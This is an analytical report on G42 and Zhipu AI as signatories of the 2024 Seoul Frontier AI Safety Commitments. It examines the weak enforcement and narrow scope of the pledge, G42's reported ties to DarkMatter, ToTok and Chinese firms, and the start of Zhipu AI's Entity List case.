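# G42 and Zhipu AI as Signatories of the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

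## What did companies promise at Seoul, and who signed?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, informally called the Seoul commitments, are a voluntary pledge by companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the pledge on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, and named sixteen companies that had agreed to it. The signatories are the companies on the UK government's list.

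Nine of the sixteen signatories were American, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others included G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that reporters had already linked to the surveillance firm DarkMatter, and Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large language models that now operates abroad as Z.ai. Eight months after Zhipu AI signed, the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to send it US-controlled goods, software or technology.

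Letting firms like these into a safety pledge may lead to norm widening, in which more companies or governments accept a safety practice, and act on it, because others have joined the agreement. It may also lead to reputation laundering, in which a firm gains trust from a respectable association without changing the conduct that damaged its reputation. Both can happen at once, or neither. How likely each is depends partly on what the companies promised.

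### From Bletchley to Seoul

The Seoul meeting followed the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, all 28 governments at Bletchley signed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on cooperating over the risks of AI. Companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and those attending agreed to work with Britain's new AI Safety Institute on tests before release, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. Computer Weekly noted that by late April 2024 Politico was reporting that three of the four major developers involved had not yet given the institute access for such tests.

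At Seoul, six months after Bletchley, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol chaired a virtual session for world leaders on the first day, and ministers met on the second. Governments issued their own texts, separate from the company pledge. China had signed at Bletchley but did not sign the Seoul Declaration, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. It also did not join the 27 nations and the European Union that agreed a Ministerial Statement on the final day, according to the law firm Freshfields. Zhipu AI therefore signed the company pledge even though its government signed neither the declaration nor the statement.

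The central idea of the pledge was the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* traces the Seoul text to them. Those three companies could mostly continue what they were doing, while most of the other signatories had to write a framework for the first time.

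### The eight paragraphs

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text from the official page. The text has three "outcomes" and eight numbered paragraphs. Signatories promised to build and release their frontier models responsibly, and to show how they had done so by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025.

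The first outcome concerns the management of risk and takes up five paragraphs.

- **Paragraph I** is about assessment. Companies examine the risks of a model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, the context in which people build and use it, and how well their safeguards reduce the risks of foreseeable use and misuse. They should also consider test results from outsiders, again "as appropriate".
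- **Paragraph II** is about thresholds. A threshold is a level of capability or risk that a company says it will treat as intolerable unless it has adequate safeguards. A company might, for instance, draw the line at a model able to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. It must explain how it chose its thresholds, give specific examples, and monitor how close its models come to them.
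- **Paragraph III** is about safeguards. Companies describe how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or by protecting its unreleased weights. Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and anyone who obtains them can run it.
- **Paragraph IV** is about what happens at the threshold. Companies set out the steps they will take if a model reaches it, and continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it. In the extreme they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
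- **Paragraph V** is about improvement. Companies keep investing in their ability to do all of the above, and take account of new science and international standards.

The second outcome, accountability, has one paragraph, VI, in which companies promise to assign people, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work and to keep their internal governance under review. The third outcome is transparency. In paragraph VII, companies promise to publish how they are carrying out the pledge, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors, including their own governments, as appropriate. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain how outsiders, if any, help to assess their models, their frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks.

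Signatories also affirm a list of current best practices, which is separate from the numbered paragraphs. It includes red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find faults), incentives for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and video, public reporting of what a model can and cannot do, and research on risks to society. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they say so publicly and give reasons.

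The promise in paragraph IV to stop is the most demanding part, but it seems weaker than some have described it, because the company chooses the threshold, tests its own model against it and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the promise a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure to deploy. However, if the threshold is high or vague, the company could carry on in almost any circumstances without breaking its promise. How much the promise constrains each company therefore depends on what the company writes in its framework, and a company that publishes no framework has not yet said where it would stop.

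Paragraph III is also limited because it mentions security only for *unreleased* weights. Some developers choose to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run or alter outside the developer's control. The Technology Innovation Institute, the other signatory from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), mentioned its commitment to open-sourcing its language models in its statement welcoming the pledge. The text does not forbid this. But a developer cannot take back an open-weight model, so it would have to settle any question about thresholds before release.

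### What the text leaves out

The published terms set no entry requirements for signing. They did not require a minimum safety record, proof that a signatory had a frontier model, or an inquiry into its owners or customers.

The commitments don't require an auditor either. Paragraph I mentions independent evaluators only as one possible source of test results. Paragraph VIII is weaker still, since companies need only explain how outsiders take part, "if at all". A company that involved no outsiders and said so would technically comply. Voluntary pledges can include independent audits. They were among the main elements of a different pledge that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

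The text contains no penalty for missing the Paris deadline or breaching a threshold, and no procedure for removing a signatory. In July 2025, a member of parliament asked the British government what it was doing to help ensure that the companies honoured their commitments. Technology minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected signatories to "stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute, as the British testing body was by then called, was holding discussions with all major developers. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which republishes the exchange, mentions no sanction.

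METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, lists twelve companies with published policies out of the twenty that had signed by then. G42 is among the twelve, but Zhipu AI is not. A June 2026 archived copy of the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows no logged updates after February 2025, and no company had lost its place on the list for failing to publish.

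Supporters argued that publication would partly make up for the lack of enforcement. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but thought regulation would have to accompany it. Both statements appear in the hosts' announcement, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

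The later evidence favours Bengio. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and found the promises so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. Readers can still compare the frameworks and see which companies have published none. The pledge is therefore a real improvement on having none, though much weaker than an audit.

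### Does the pledge reach surveillance?

All references to models and systems in the pledge are to frontier AI, which it defines as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models. Face-recognition systems, phone-hacking tools and programs that track cars across a city's cameras are not general-purpose, so a company could sell all three to a security service and paragraphs I to VIII would not apply.

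Under this definition, a developer some months behind the leaders could also argue that none of its own models match the most advanced, so the pledge covers none of them. The hosts do not seem to have read it that way, since the UK government described the sixteen signatories as representing "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". But the wording allows this argument, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether it is valid.

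If a company has a frontier model and sells access to a security service, paragraph I is the most promising basis for applying the commitments, because it requires the company to consider the context of deployment as well as foreseeable use and misuse. On a natural reading, a company that can foresee the customer using the model to sift dissidents' messages should take that into account. However, paragraph II concerns only "severe risks", which the text does not define. The governments' Ministerial Statement gives some idea of what people at the summit had in mind. Freshfields mentions helping malicious actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, and models evading human oversight. A company could decide for itself whether mass surveillance is also severe and, if so, set a threshold for it. If it decided that mass surveillance is not severe, the duties in paragraphs III and IV to reduce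 the risk or stop would not arise.

The remaining clauses add little. The commitment to secure model weights concerns theft and does not restrict sales to customers. The transparency paragraph exempts commercial secrets, and a company might invoke that exemption for a security contract. The best practices include publicly reporting models' "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" and prioritising research on societal risks. These two come closest to the subject, but neither restricts whom a company sells to. The text does not contain the words "surveillance", "human rights", "privacy" or "military".

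Participants at these summits had considered such issues. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed, listed human rights, privacy and data protection among the matters to address, Computer Weekly reported. The Ministerial Statement at Seoul affirmed its signatories' commitment to relevant international law, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. At Bletchley, a reporter asked how seriously to take the language on rights, given the poor records of some governments that had signed. The French finance minister, whose country was to host the Paris summit, answered that it was not the right forum for discussing those records.

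The narrow scope is defensible because a text about catastrophic risks from a few very capable models is easier to agree on than one about policing or war, and firms from countries with very different politics could all sign it. But a signatory can comply in full without changing its surveillance business, if it has one, so its signature is not evidence of good conduct in that business.

### The role of home governments

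The Seoul commitments define a company's home government as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. Companies should set their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", and should align them with relevant international agreements to which those governments are party. The commitments also list home governments as possible evaluators of models and possible recipients of information too sensitive to publish.

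The arrangement makes sense if a government is an outside check on a company. The government may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that the company does not, and it can legislate if it dislikes what the company tells it. The arrangement also spares the company from having to reveal its secrets to a foreign state. It assumes that the two are separate enough for the government to correct the company.

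G42's home government is the UAE's, whose national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also chairs the company's board, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. If G42 asked the government for advice on thresholds, the request could therefore reach its own chairman. Sheikh Tahnoon is a brother of the UAE's president and has been national security adviser since 2016, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026). He still held the post in October 2026, when The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026) appeared.

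Zhipu AI's home government is the Chinese government, so the company can follow the clause by taking advice from Beijing. The Seoul Ministerial Statement only set the ambition to develop shared risk thresholds. If other governments agree on thresholds under it, Zhipu AI need not align with them unless China also becomes a party.

None of this shows that either government has influenced a threshold or received confidential test results. The clause is permissive, and "as appropriate" would let a company avoid consulting its government entirely. But the pledge relies on each company's own government for outside scrutiny, and that government may have an interest in what the company sells. The pledge names no other body with a duty to scrutinize the company.

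### The signatories

The table lists the companies by home country. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* gives the countries of the original sixteen, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the four additions.

| Home country | Signed, 21 May 2024 | Added, 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
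| China | Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The hosts emphasised where the companies came from. Their summary of the announcement mentioned companies "including from China and the UAE", and the opening paragraphs named Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. G42 appeared only in the list and in a statement from its chief technology officer, Kiril Evtimov, who spoke of "committing to rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance". Zhipu AI's chief executive, Peng Zhang, wrote more generally about aligning AI with human values and mentioned neither frameworks nor thresholds. The two statements added nothing to the firms' pledge, but they put both firms in a British government press release alongside Anthropic, Google DeepMind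 and OpenAI.

The British government updated the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. It added four names and kept Zhipu AI, which the United States had placed on the Entity List about three weeks earlier. A US export control does not oblige Britain to act, and the pledge has no rule that counts a foreign trade restriction against a signatory. The ministry did not respond to MLex's requests for comment on the new list, so it is not known whether officials discussed the matter and decided to keep the company, or never considered it.

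### How the hosts chose

The best account of how companies were selected concerns the Chinese ones. Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit because they had concluded that the pledge needed support from the world's other leading AI power. Zhipu AI was the only one to sign at Seoul. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), he adds that the others did not necessarily stay out for lack of interest. He does not name them or describe any checks on the companies approached.

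If he is right, Zhipu AI was on the list partly because the hosts wanted a Chinese participant and partly because it was willing to sign. Its inclusion would not mean that the hosts had found it to be the safest or most trustworthy Chinese developer. A pledge about global risks would have looked weak without a Chinese signatory, and the hosts had little choice when only one Chinese company agreed.

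No comparable account exists for G42. The closest to an official explanation came from a spokesperson for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), who told Computer Weekly that including companies from the United States, Europe, the UAE and China would "set a precedent for global standards on AI safety". This explains why an Emirati company was wanted, but not why G42 was chosen, and the UAE had another signatory, the Technology Innovation Institute.

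In response to a freedom-of-information request, DSIT did disclose selection criteria for a related event, the AI Safety Institute's invitation-only conference on safety frameworks in San Francisco in November 2024. According to DSIT's *Response* (2024), the main audience was staff of signatory companies who were working on the commitments. According to a second DSIT *Response* (2024), outside researchers needed a record of high-quality work on the conference's topics, or such work in progress, and there was room for only 90 people in total. No equivalent criteria for joining the pledge are public, and neither host has published any record of checking the owners, customers or past conduct of the companies it admitted.

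## What ties G42 to DarkMatter and to surveillance?

Before the Seoul summit, press reports going back to 2019 had linked G42 to DarkMatter through G42's chief executive, to a messaging app that US officials considered a spying tool, and to surveillance software for police forces. US officials also suspected G42 of hiding how much it worked with Chinese companies. Some of these reports rest on public company filings, but others rest on unnamed officials describing classified material and are much harder to check.

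### DarkMatter and Project Raven

DarkMatter was a cybersecurity company in Abu Dhabi. Its founder, Faisal al-Bannai, was the son of a retired major general in the Dubai police and had built a business reselling mobile phones. In an interview with the Associated Press (2018), al-Bannai said DarkMatter had about 650 employees and that government agencies made up 80% of its customers. He acknowledged hiring former analysts from the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. He denied that the company took part in any hacking.

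Some evidence already contradicted this. In 2016 Simone Margaritelli, an Italian security researcher, wrote that at a job interview in Dubai, a company representative had described a plan to place electronic probes around Emirati cities, which hackers would use to break into people's devices. The Intercept's *Spies for Hire* then cited more than five unnamed sources who said DarkMatter or a subsidiary was recruiting for offensive work. DarkMatter called Margaritelli's account not credible and said his interviewer was only an advisory consultant, though several sources said the man was an employee with a company email address.

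The fullest account came from Reuters in January 2019. Its reporters described Project Raven, a secret operation in which former US intelligence staff helped the UAE spy on other governments, militants and human rights activists. An American contractor, CyberPoint, had supplied the staff from about 2014. In 2016 the UAE gave the work to DarkMatter, and several CyberPoint employees moved there. (DarkMatter had already confirmed to The Intercept that some of its staff came from CyberPoint, while saying there was nothing unusual about it.)

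One of the team's tools, Karma, could break into an iPhone using the owner's phone number or email address, without the owner clicking on anything. Operators could then see passwords, messages, photos and location data. Their reported targets included the emir of Qatar, the Yemeni Nobel laureate Tawakkol Karman, and the wife of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati activist in prison. Reuters reported that the targets also included Americans after the move to DarkMatter. But Daniel Wolford, a former DarkMatter employee, told Ars Technica that the team had not hacked Americans and that its job was to advise and train the Emiratis.

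A later criminal case supports Reuters on the main points. In September 2021 three former members of the US intelligence services and military, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, settled charges of computer fraud and illegal technology exports arising from their work for the UAE. They agreed to pay a combined $1.68 million or so, help investigators, and never again hold a US security clearance. In return, prosecutors deferred the case, so the evidence was never tested at trial. In August 2022 the State Department also barred them from arms-export activities for three years. These agreements did not involve G42.

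### Peng Xiao's years at Pegasus

The clearest link between G42 and DarkMatter is Peng Xiao, who has run G42 since it began in 2018. Asia Times, citing his LinkedIn profile, reports that he was chief technology officer of MicroStrategy, an American software company, from 1999 to 2014, and chief executive of Pegasus, a DarkMatter subsidiary, from 2015 to 2018. The subsidiary was unrelated to the Israeli company NSO Group's phone spyware, also called Pegasus.

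The Wire China, a business news site, also found Chinese corporate records listing Xiao as executive director of a Beijing subsidiary that Pegasus opened in 2015. The records are consistent with his own profile, and G42 does not seem to have contested the records or the profile.

Surveillance was a large part of what Pegasus sold. Al-Bannai told the Associated Press in 2018 that Pegasus had a "big data" contract with the Dubai police, and gave an example suggesting that officers could pool hours of video to track anyone in the emirate. According to *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China* (Mazzetti and Wong, 2023), a New York Times report, Pegasus also agreed in 2017 to develop surveillance technology for police forces with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. The Wire China describes the agreement more mildly, as covering "smart city and public safety technology".

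So Xiao ran a surveillance business for DarkMatter while the company was running Project Raven. None of these accounts says that Pegasus did any of Raven's hacking or that Xiao knew about it. Tracking people through city cameras is different from hacking their phones, and The Intercept's sources thought DarkMatter probably hid its offensive projects from its defensive staff. As the head of a subsidiary, Xiao might well have known more than an ordinary engineer, but that is a guess.

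### Staff and assets

In 2020, BuzzFeed News' *To Build Its COVID-19 Task Force, Las Vegas Partnered With A Company* reported that G42 "shares a number of staff with DarkMatter". It named only Xiao, who said he had left two years earlier, so "shares" may be too strong.

The Wire China also reports that Zhou Xiaodong, chief technology officer of G42's subsidiary Presight, used to work at both Pegasus and MicroStrategy. It identifies Li Xiaoxu as general manager of a G42 company in Beijing and, according to the same corporate data, supervisor of Pegasus's Chinese subsidiary. Unless the register was out of date, Li held positions in both groups at once. That is better evidence of a continuing link than Xiao's former job, although it concerns a small Chinese subsidiary whose activities are unclear.

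The evidence that DarkMatter's assets moved to G42 is weaker. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital surveillance, told the Times that G42 "seems to have absorbed assets and personnel". He was referring to YeeCall, a Chinese chat app, not to DarkMatter. None of these reports cites a filing in which DarkMatter's business passed to G42. By early 2021, DarkMatter's main cyber activities had gone to a different Emirati company, Digital14.

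The strongest claim of a corporate tie comes from a letter by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024). Its Republican chairman, Mike Gallagher, told the US Commerce Department that DarkMatter was "a corporate affiliate of G42". He cited documents the committee had reviewed but did not say who owned shares in what. He also listed five companies in China and Hong Kong with DarkMatter in their names, again without showing who owned them. DarkMatter did have a research centre in China, so a connection is possible, but a shared name does not prove one. Gallagher was also imprecise about the US enforcement case, writing that the State Department had acted against DarkMatter when it had acted against three people who used to work there. Without the documents, the word "affiliate" is therefore weak evidence of a corporate tie.

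G42 denies all of this. In January 2020 it told the Associated Press that it had "no connection to DarkMatter, whatsoever" and did not answer further questions (*Co-creator defends suspected UAE spying app called ToTok*). Nothing public clearly disproves the statement if "connection" means common ownership or a current contract, but its chief executive had spent about three years running a DarkMatter subsidiary, so the statement was wrong if ties through people count.

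### ToTok

ToTok was a free app for voice and video calls. The UAE blocks such calls on Skype and WhatsApp, and iPhones sold there come without FaceTime. Most residents are foreigners with relatives abroad, so a legal alternative was attractive, and millions of people downloaded ToTok within a few months. In December 2019 the New York Times, citing unnamed US officials familiar with classified intelligence, reported that the Emirati government was using the app to try to track users' conversations, movements and relationships.

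Apple and Google removed ToTok from their stores, and Apple told Fortune (2019) that it was investigating. The app returned to Google's store in early January 2020 and disappeared again six weeks later.

The Associated Press found that G42 was ToTok's sole registered shareholder in the company register of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a free zone. The entries disappeared from the online database after suspicions about the app emerged, and they reappeared after the reporter asked about them. A spokeswoman blamed a "data migration" problem. ToTok's co-creator, Giacomo Ziani, said there was another substantial investor but would not name it, so the register may be incomplete.

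The app's link to DarkMatter is less certain. Apple's store listed the developer as a company called Breej Holding, which the Times thought was "most likely a front company affiliated with DarkMatter". But the filings Marczak cited name Breej's sole director as Hassan al-Rumaithi, the adopted son of G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed. An executive of the sheikh's company Royal Group was sole director of another firm, ToTok Technology. On this evidence, ToTok had closer ties to the sheikh's circle than to DarkMatter, though the two may overlap.

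Whether the government spied through ToTok is harder to settle. The Times asked Patrick Wardle, a former NSA hacker who publishes his research at Objective-See, to analyze the app. He posted a decrypted copy and recordings of its network traffic so that others could check his work. Ziani often quoted Wardle's conclusion that the app "simply does what it claims to do", but left out the next sentence, in which Wardle called this the genius of the surveillance operation. Marczak said people were installing the spyware themselves. Users had agreed to let ToTok access their microphone, pictures and location, so it could collect data on much of the population without any hidden trick.

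Wardle's analysis fits the officials' account but cannot confirm it, because examining the app on a phone does not show what happens to data once it reaches the company's servers. The evidence on that point is again a classified report. Mazzetti and Wong write that, according to a 2019 US intelligence assessment, Pax AI, an Emirati firm that Xiao ran, held ToTok's data. Marczak told them that the app's encryption did not stop G42 from reaching users' conversations, and that it "could have fed" a great deal to Emirati intelligence. He was describing what was possible and did not claim to have seen any data transferred.

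Ziani denied that the company collected conversations and said he knew nothing of its partners' ties to intelligence. Emirati authorities said they prohibited unlawful interception. Spying through ToTok seems probable, because the officials' account of it matches how the app worked and explains why regulators approved ToTok while they kept blocking its larger competitors. Ziani, however, said they approved it because it was too small to threaten the country's two telecoms companies. Still, nobody has published a document showing that the government received the data, or named a witness who saw this happen.

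### Sheikh Tahnoon's control

The sheikh's chairmanship of G42 is public and undisputed, and The Wire China reports that he also founded the company. Early filings listed one director, Hamad Khalfan al-Shamsi, whom Marczak identified as the public relations manager of the sheikh's office. G42's other investors include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund; Silver Lake, an American private equity firm; and, since 2024, Microsoft.

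Mazzetti and Wong say outright that Sheikh Tahnoon controls the company. That is very likely true in practice, but the filings described by the Associated Press list directors and do not show how many shares he personally owns.

The sheikh's role as chairman matters for surveillance because he is also national security adviser. In many countries, a phone company or app developer can challenge a security service's request for data, or at least object publicly. To do the same, G42's managers would have to challenge their own chairman. Marczak called the sheikh's companies "master classes in blending state power and business". None of this proves that the sheikh has ever asked G42 for customers' data, and the company says it has privacy safeguards.

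BuzzFeed News placed G42 and DarkMatter together in an "opaque web of companies" with links to the sheikh. There is little public evidence that he was involved in DarkMatter. Al-Bannai said the firm was entirely privately held, and a spokesman told The Intercept that it received no funding from the UAE. But the firm was close to the state. Its offices were two floors from those of the UAE's electronic intelligence agency, and its head of technology research had held the same position there. These ties make it plausible that both companies served the same security establishment, but they don't show that the companies had the same owner.

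### Presight

G42 also has a surveillance business that is independent of this history. Presight, which G42 listed on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange in March 2023, sells data-analysis systems to governments and police forces. The Wire China found that Presight had contracts with the UAE government, the Maldives police and Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan. In a video from the 2023 World Police Summit, Zhou said that "law enforcement is our main pillar". In its announcement for the event, Presight presented a robotic police dog and a forensic laboratory that processes the contents of phones, laptops and servers.

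These facts are about as reliable as anything in this story because they come from the company and one of its executives. Mazzetti and Wong also report that Presight sells software "nearly identical to products popular with Chinese police". They do not name the software or say who made the comparison, though they note that US intelligence agencies had scrutinised the subsidiary.

Selling such tools is legal, and many police forces use forensic software on seized phones. The products could do more harm where courts and journalists cannot check how the police use them. The Associated Press noted that the UAE already conducts mass surveillance and faces international criticism for targeting activists and journalists. But there is no public evidence that a customer has used a Presight product to wrong a particular person.

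### The allegations about China

Washington has worried more about G42's ties to China, mostly because American technology might end up there, than about Emirati surveillance. G42 worked openly with Chinese companies for years. Huawei helped build its computing infrastructure, and in 2020 G42 partnered with the genetics company BGI on Covid tests and with the drug maker Sinopharm on a vaccine trial. When the UAE donated tests to Nevada that year, US officials warned the state not to use them, fearing that the Chinese government might obtain Americans' genetic data.

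In November 2023, Mazzetti and Wong reported that the CIA and other agencies had issued warnings about G42. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, had raised the matter with Sheikh Tahnoon at the White House that June, and the Americans had mentioned possible sanctions. The reporters relied on about a dozen people familiar with the discussions, many of them unnamed, and on two officials for the claim about genetic data. The article is mostly about whether G42 might become a conduit for American technology, and less about what it had already done. The CIA had also written a classified profile of Xiao, but the reporters could not establish its conclusions.

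G42's spokesman, Talal Al Kaissi, said the company complied with US rules and had been moving away from a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware". The Circuit's *G42 CEO hits back at allegations* reports that Xiao, who was on stage in Abu Dhabi that week, said he had not read the article but "got the gist". He said frameworks were in place to protect data but gave no specifics.

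The Wire China soon reported, from company registers, that G42 had two subsidiaries in China, both run by its chief investment officer, Zhang Xiaoping. Zhang had previously been chief operating officer of Yitu, a Chinese AI company that the United States sanctioned in 2019 for allegedly helping to surveil Uyghurs. This is another staff link to a surveillance company, and unlike most of the CIA's concerns, it comes from records.

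In December 2023, Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 was winding down its relationship with Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. He attributed this to pressure from the US government and American partners. "We cannot work with both sides," he said (Fortune, 2024). Fortune (2023) also quotes him as saying that G42 could not "do much more" with its earlier Chinese partners if it wanted to deepen the American relationship.

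In a January 2024 letter, Gallagher asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 and thirteen subsidiaries and affiliates, including Presight, to the Entity List. He alleged that G42 worked extensively with China's military and intelligence services, and asked the department to explain by 2 February any decision not to list a company. As a chairman, he could request an investigation but could not impose export controls himself. The department later licensed chip exports to G42.

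In its *Statement on the New York Times article*, G42 "categorically" denied connections to the Chinese government or its military industry. It said that its partnerships with Chinese companies were normal for a global technology business, and that since 2022 its strategy in advanced technology had been to align with American partners and not engage with Chinese companies.

The 2022 date is difficult to reconcile with other reports. In early 2023 G42's investment fund bought about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Shortly before its listing that March, Presight agreed to cooperate on AI with the Singapore arm of Tongdun, a Chinese company. G42 could answer that a small shareholding is not a technology partnership, but the Tongdun agreement is harder to explain. Al Kaissi's account of talks with Microsoft supports the 2022 date for computing equipment, so the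 strategy may have begun there and reached the rest of the group later.

The fund then told the Financial Times that it had "divested from all its investments in China" (*Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*). In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, was taking on G42's China fund. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security For Sale*, a 2026 report attacking the Trump administration's dealings with the UAE, treats the transfer as an attempt to hide G42's ties to Beijing. The transfer alone does not show an intention to hide anything, and Bloomberg had already reported it. But if the holdings only moved to another Abu Dhabi firm, the divestment reduced G42's exposure to China more than the emirate's.

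The most serious allegation emerged in October 2025, more than a year after G42 signed the Seoul commitments. The Financial Times reported that US intelligence had learned in 2022 of G42 technology reaching Huawei, and that China had used the technology to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. It included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. The Financial Times had six sources, two of whom described the transfer to Huawei, according to the India.com news summary *India's close Muslim friend provided China with military technology used by Pakistan*.

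It was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. Some later accounts omit these qualifications. The Senate Democrats write that intelligence officials caught G42 providing "U.S. technology", while Middle East Eye calls it G42's technology and does not say it was American. This matters because US export controls would apply much more directly to American technology.

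If the report is right, G42's dealings with Huawei had military consequences, whatever the company intended, and US officials had a specific transfer in mind, not just a general fear, when they pressed the sheikh in 2023. But the intelligence remains secret, and because it concerns events at least two years before the Seoul summit, it cannot show that G42 broke a promise it made there.

In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the CIA had sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to find out whether the United States could trust G42. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* reports that he examined Xiao, the company's technology and its security practices, and gradually became a channel for telling Emirati officials what Washington wanted. G42 replaced Chinese technology and accepted more security requirements. The operation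 helped ease American suspicions.

*无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (环球时报), read the same story as a vindication and claimed that US intelligence had been unable to confirm anything beyond ordinary business between G42 and China. The newspaper has an obvious interest in this reading, and The Jerusalem Post's summary contains no such finding. Officials can also become less suspicious because a company has changed, even if their earlier suspicions were correct. When Washington loosened G42's access to chips that month, some critics still warned that Beijing could end up renting the computing power, according to Mattone's *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026).

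### How well established each link is

G42 can fairly be called surveillance-linked, meaning that it reportedly shares owners, staff, products or customers with surveillance operations. The evidence for this is Presight's products and police customers, G42's shareholding in ToTok, and the chief executive's earlier career. The label doesn't depend on the claim that G42 is DarkMatter under another name, which the company has denied most firmly and which has the weakest public evidence.

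| Claim | Main evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao ran a DarkMatter subsidiary before G42 | His LinkedIn profile and corporate records | Well established |
| Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42 | Official announcements | Well established |
| G42 was ToTok's registered shareholder | Abu Dhabi company filings | Well established |
| Presight sells surveillance products to police | Company announcements and an executive on video | Well established |
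| G42 worked closely with Huawei and other Chinese firms until at least 2023 | Corporate records and G42's own statements | Well established |
| Several other people moved from DarkMatter's group to G42 | Records for a few individuals, and a general press claim | Probable |
| The Emirati government spied through ToTok | Unnamed US officials, with a technical analysis that fits | Probable; the app's makers deny it |
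| DarkMatter is a corporate affiliate of G42, or passed assets to it | A congressional letter citing unpublished documents | Disputed; G42 denies any connection |
| G42 worked with China's military or intelligence services | The same letter | Disputed; G42 denies it |
| G42 technology improved Chinese missiles | Unnamed sources describing secret intelligence | Disputed; G42 denies military ties in general |

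All five well-established links were public by the end of 2023, and the British and South Korean governments could have found them with a few days' reading before they announced G42 as a signatory. The press did not report the missile allegation until October 2025, and it is not known whether the Americans had told either government about it.

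## Why is Zhipu AI on the US Entity List, and what does the listing do?

The United States put Zhipu AI on the Entity List in January 2025 because a committee of federal departments had decided that the company's research was helping to modernise China's armed forces. Mike Gallagher had asked the government to list G42 a year earlier, but it did not. The case against Zhipu AI therefore appears stronger, but outsiders can check much less of it because the committee published only its conclusion, while several of the allegations against G42 rest on company filings.

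### A company out of Tsinghua University

Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu AI in 2019, according to CAISI (2026), the US government centre that tests AI models. The company still has close ties to the university. They run joint research groups, and Li Juanzi, one of the founders, is a professor there. Peng Zhang, a founder and the chief executive, worked at the university until 2020.

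Zhipu AI's main product is GLM, a family of large language models that it began releasing in 2021. In 2022 it let anyone download GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model with 130 billion parameters, and it has released most of its later models openly too. According to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, by mid-2026 GLM-5.2 had topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model works through programming tasks largely on its own.

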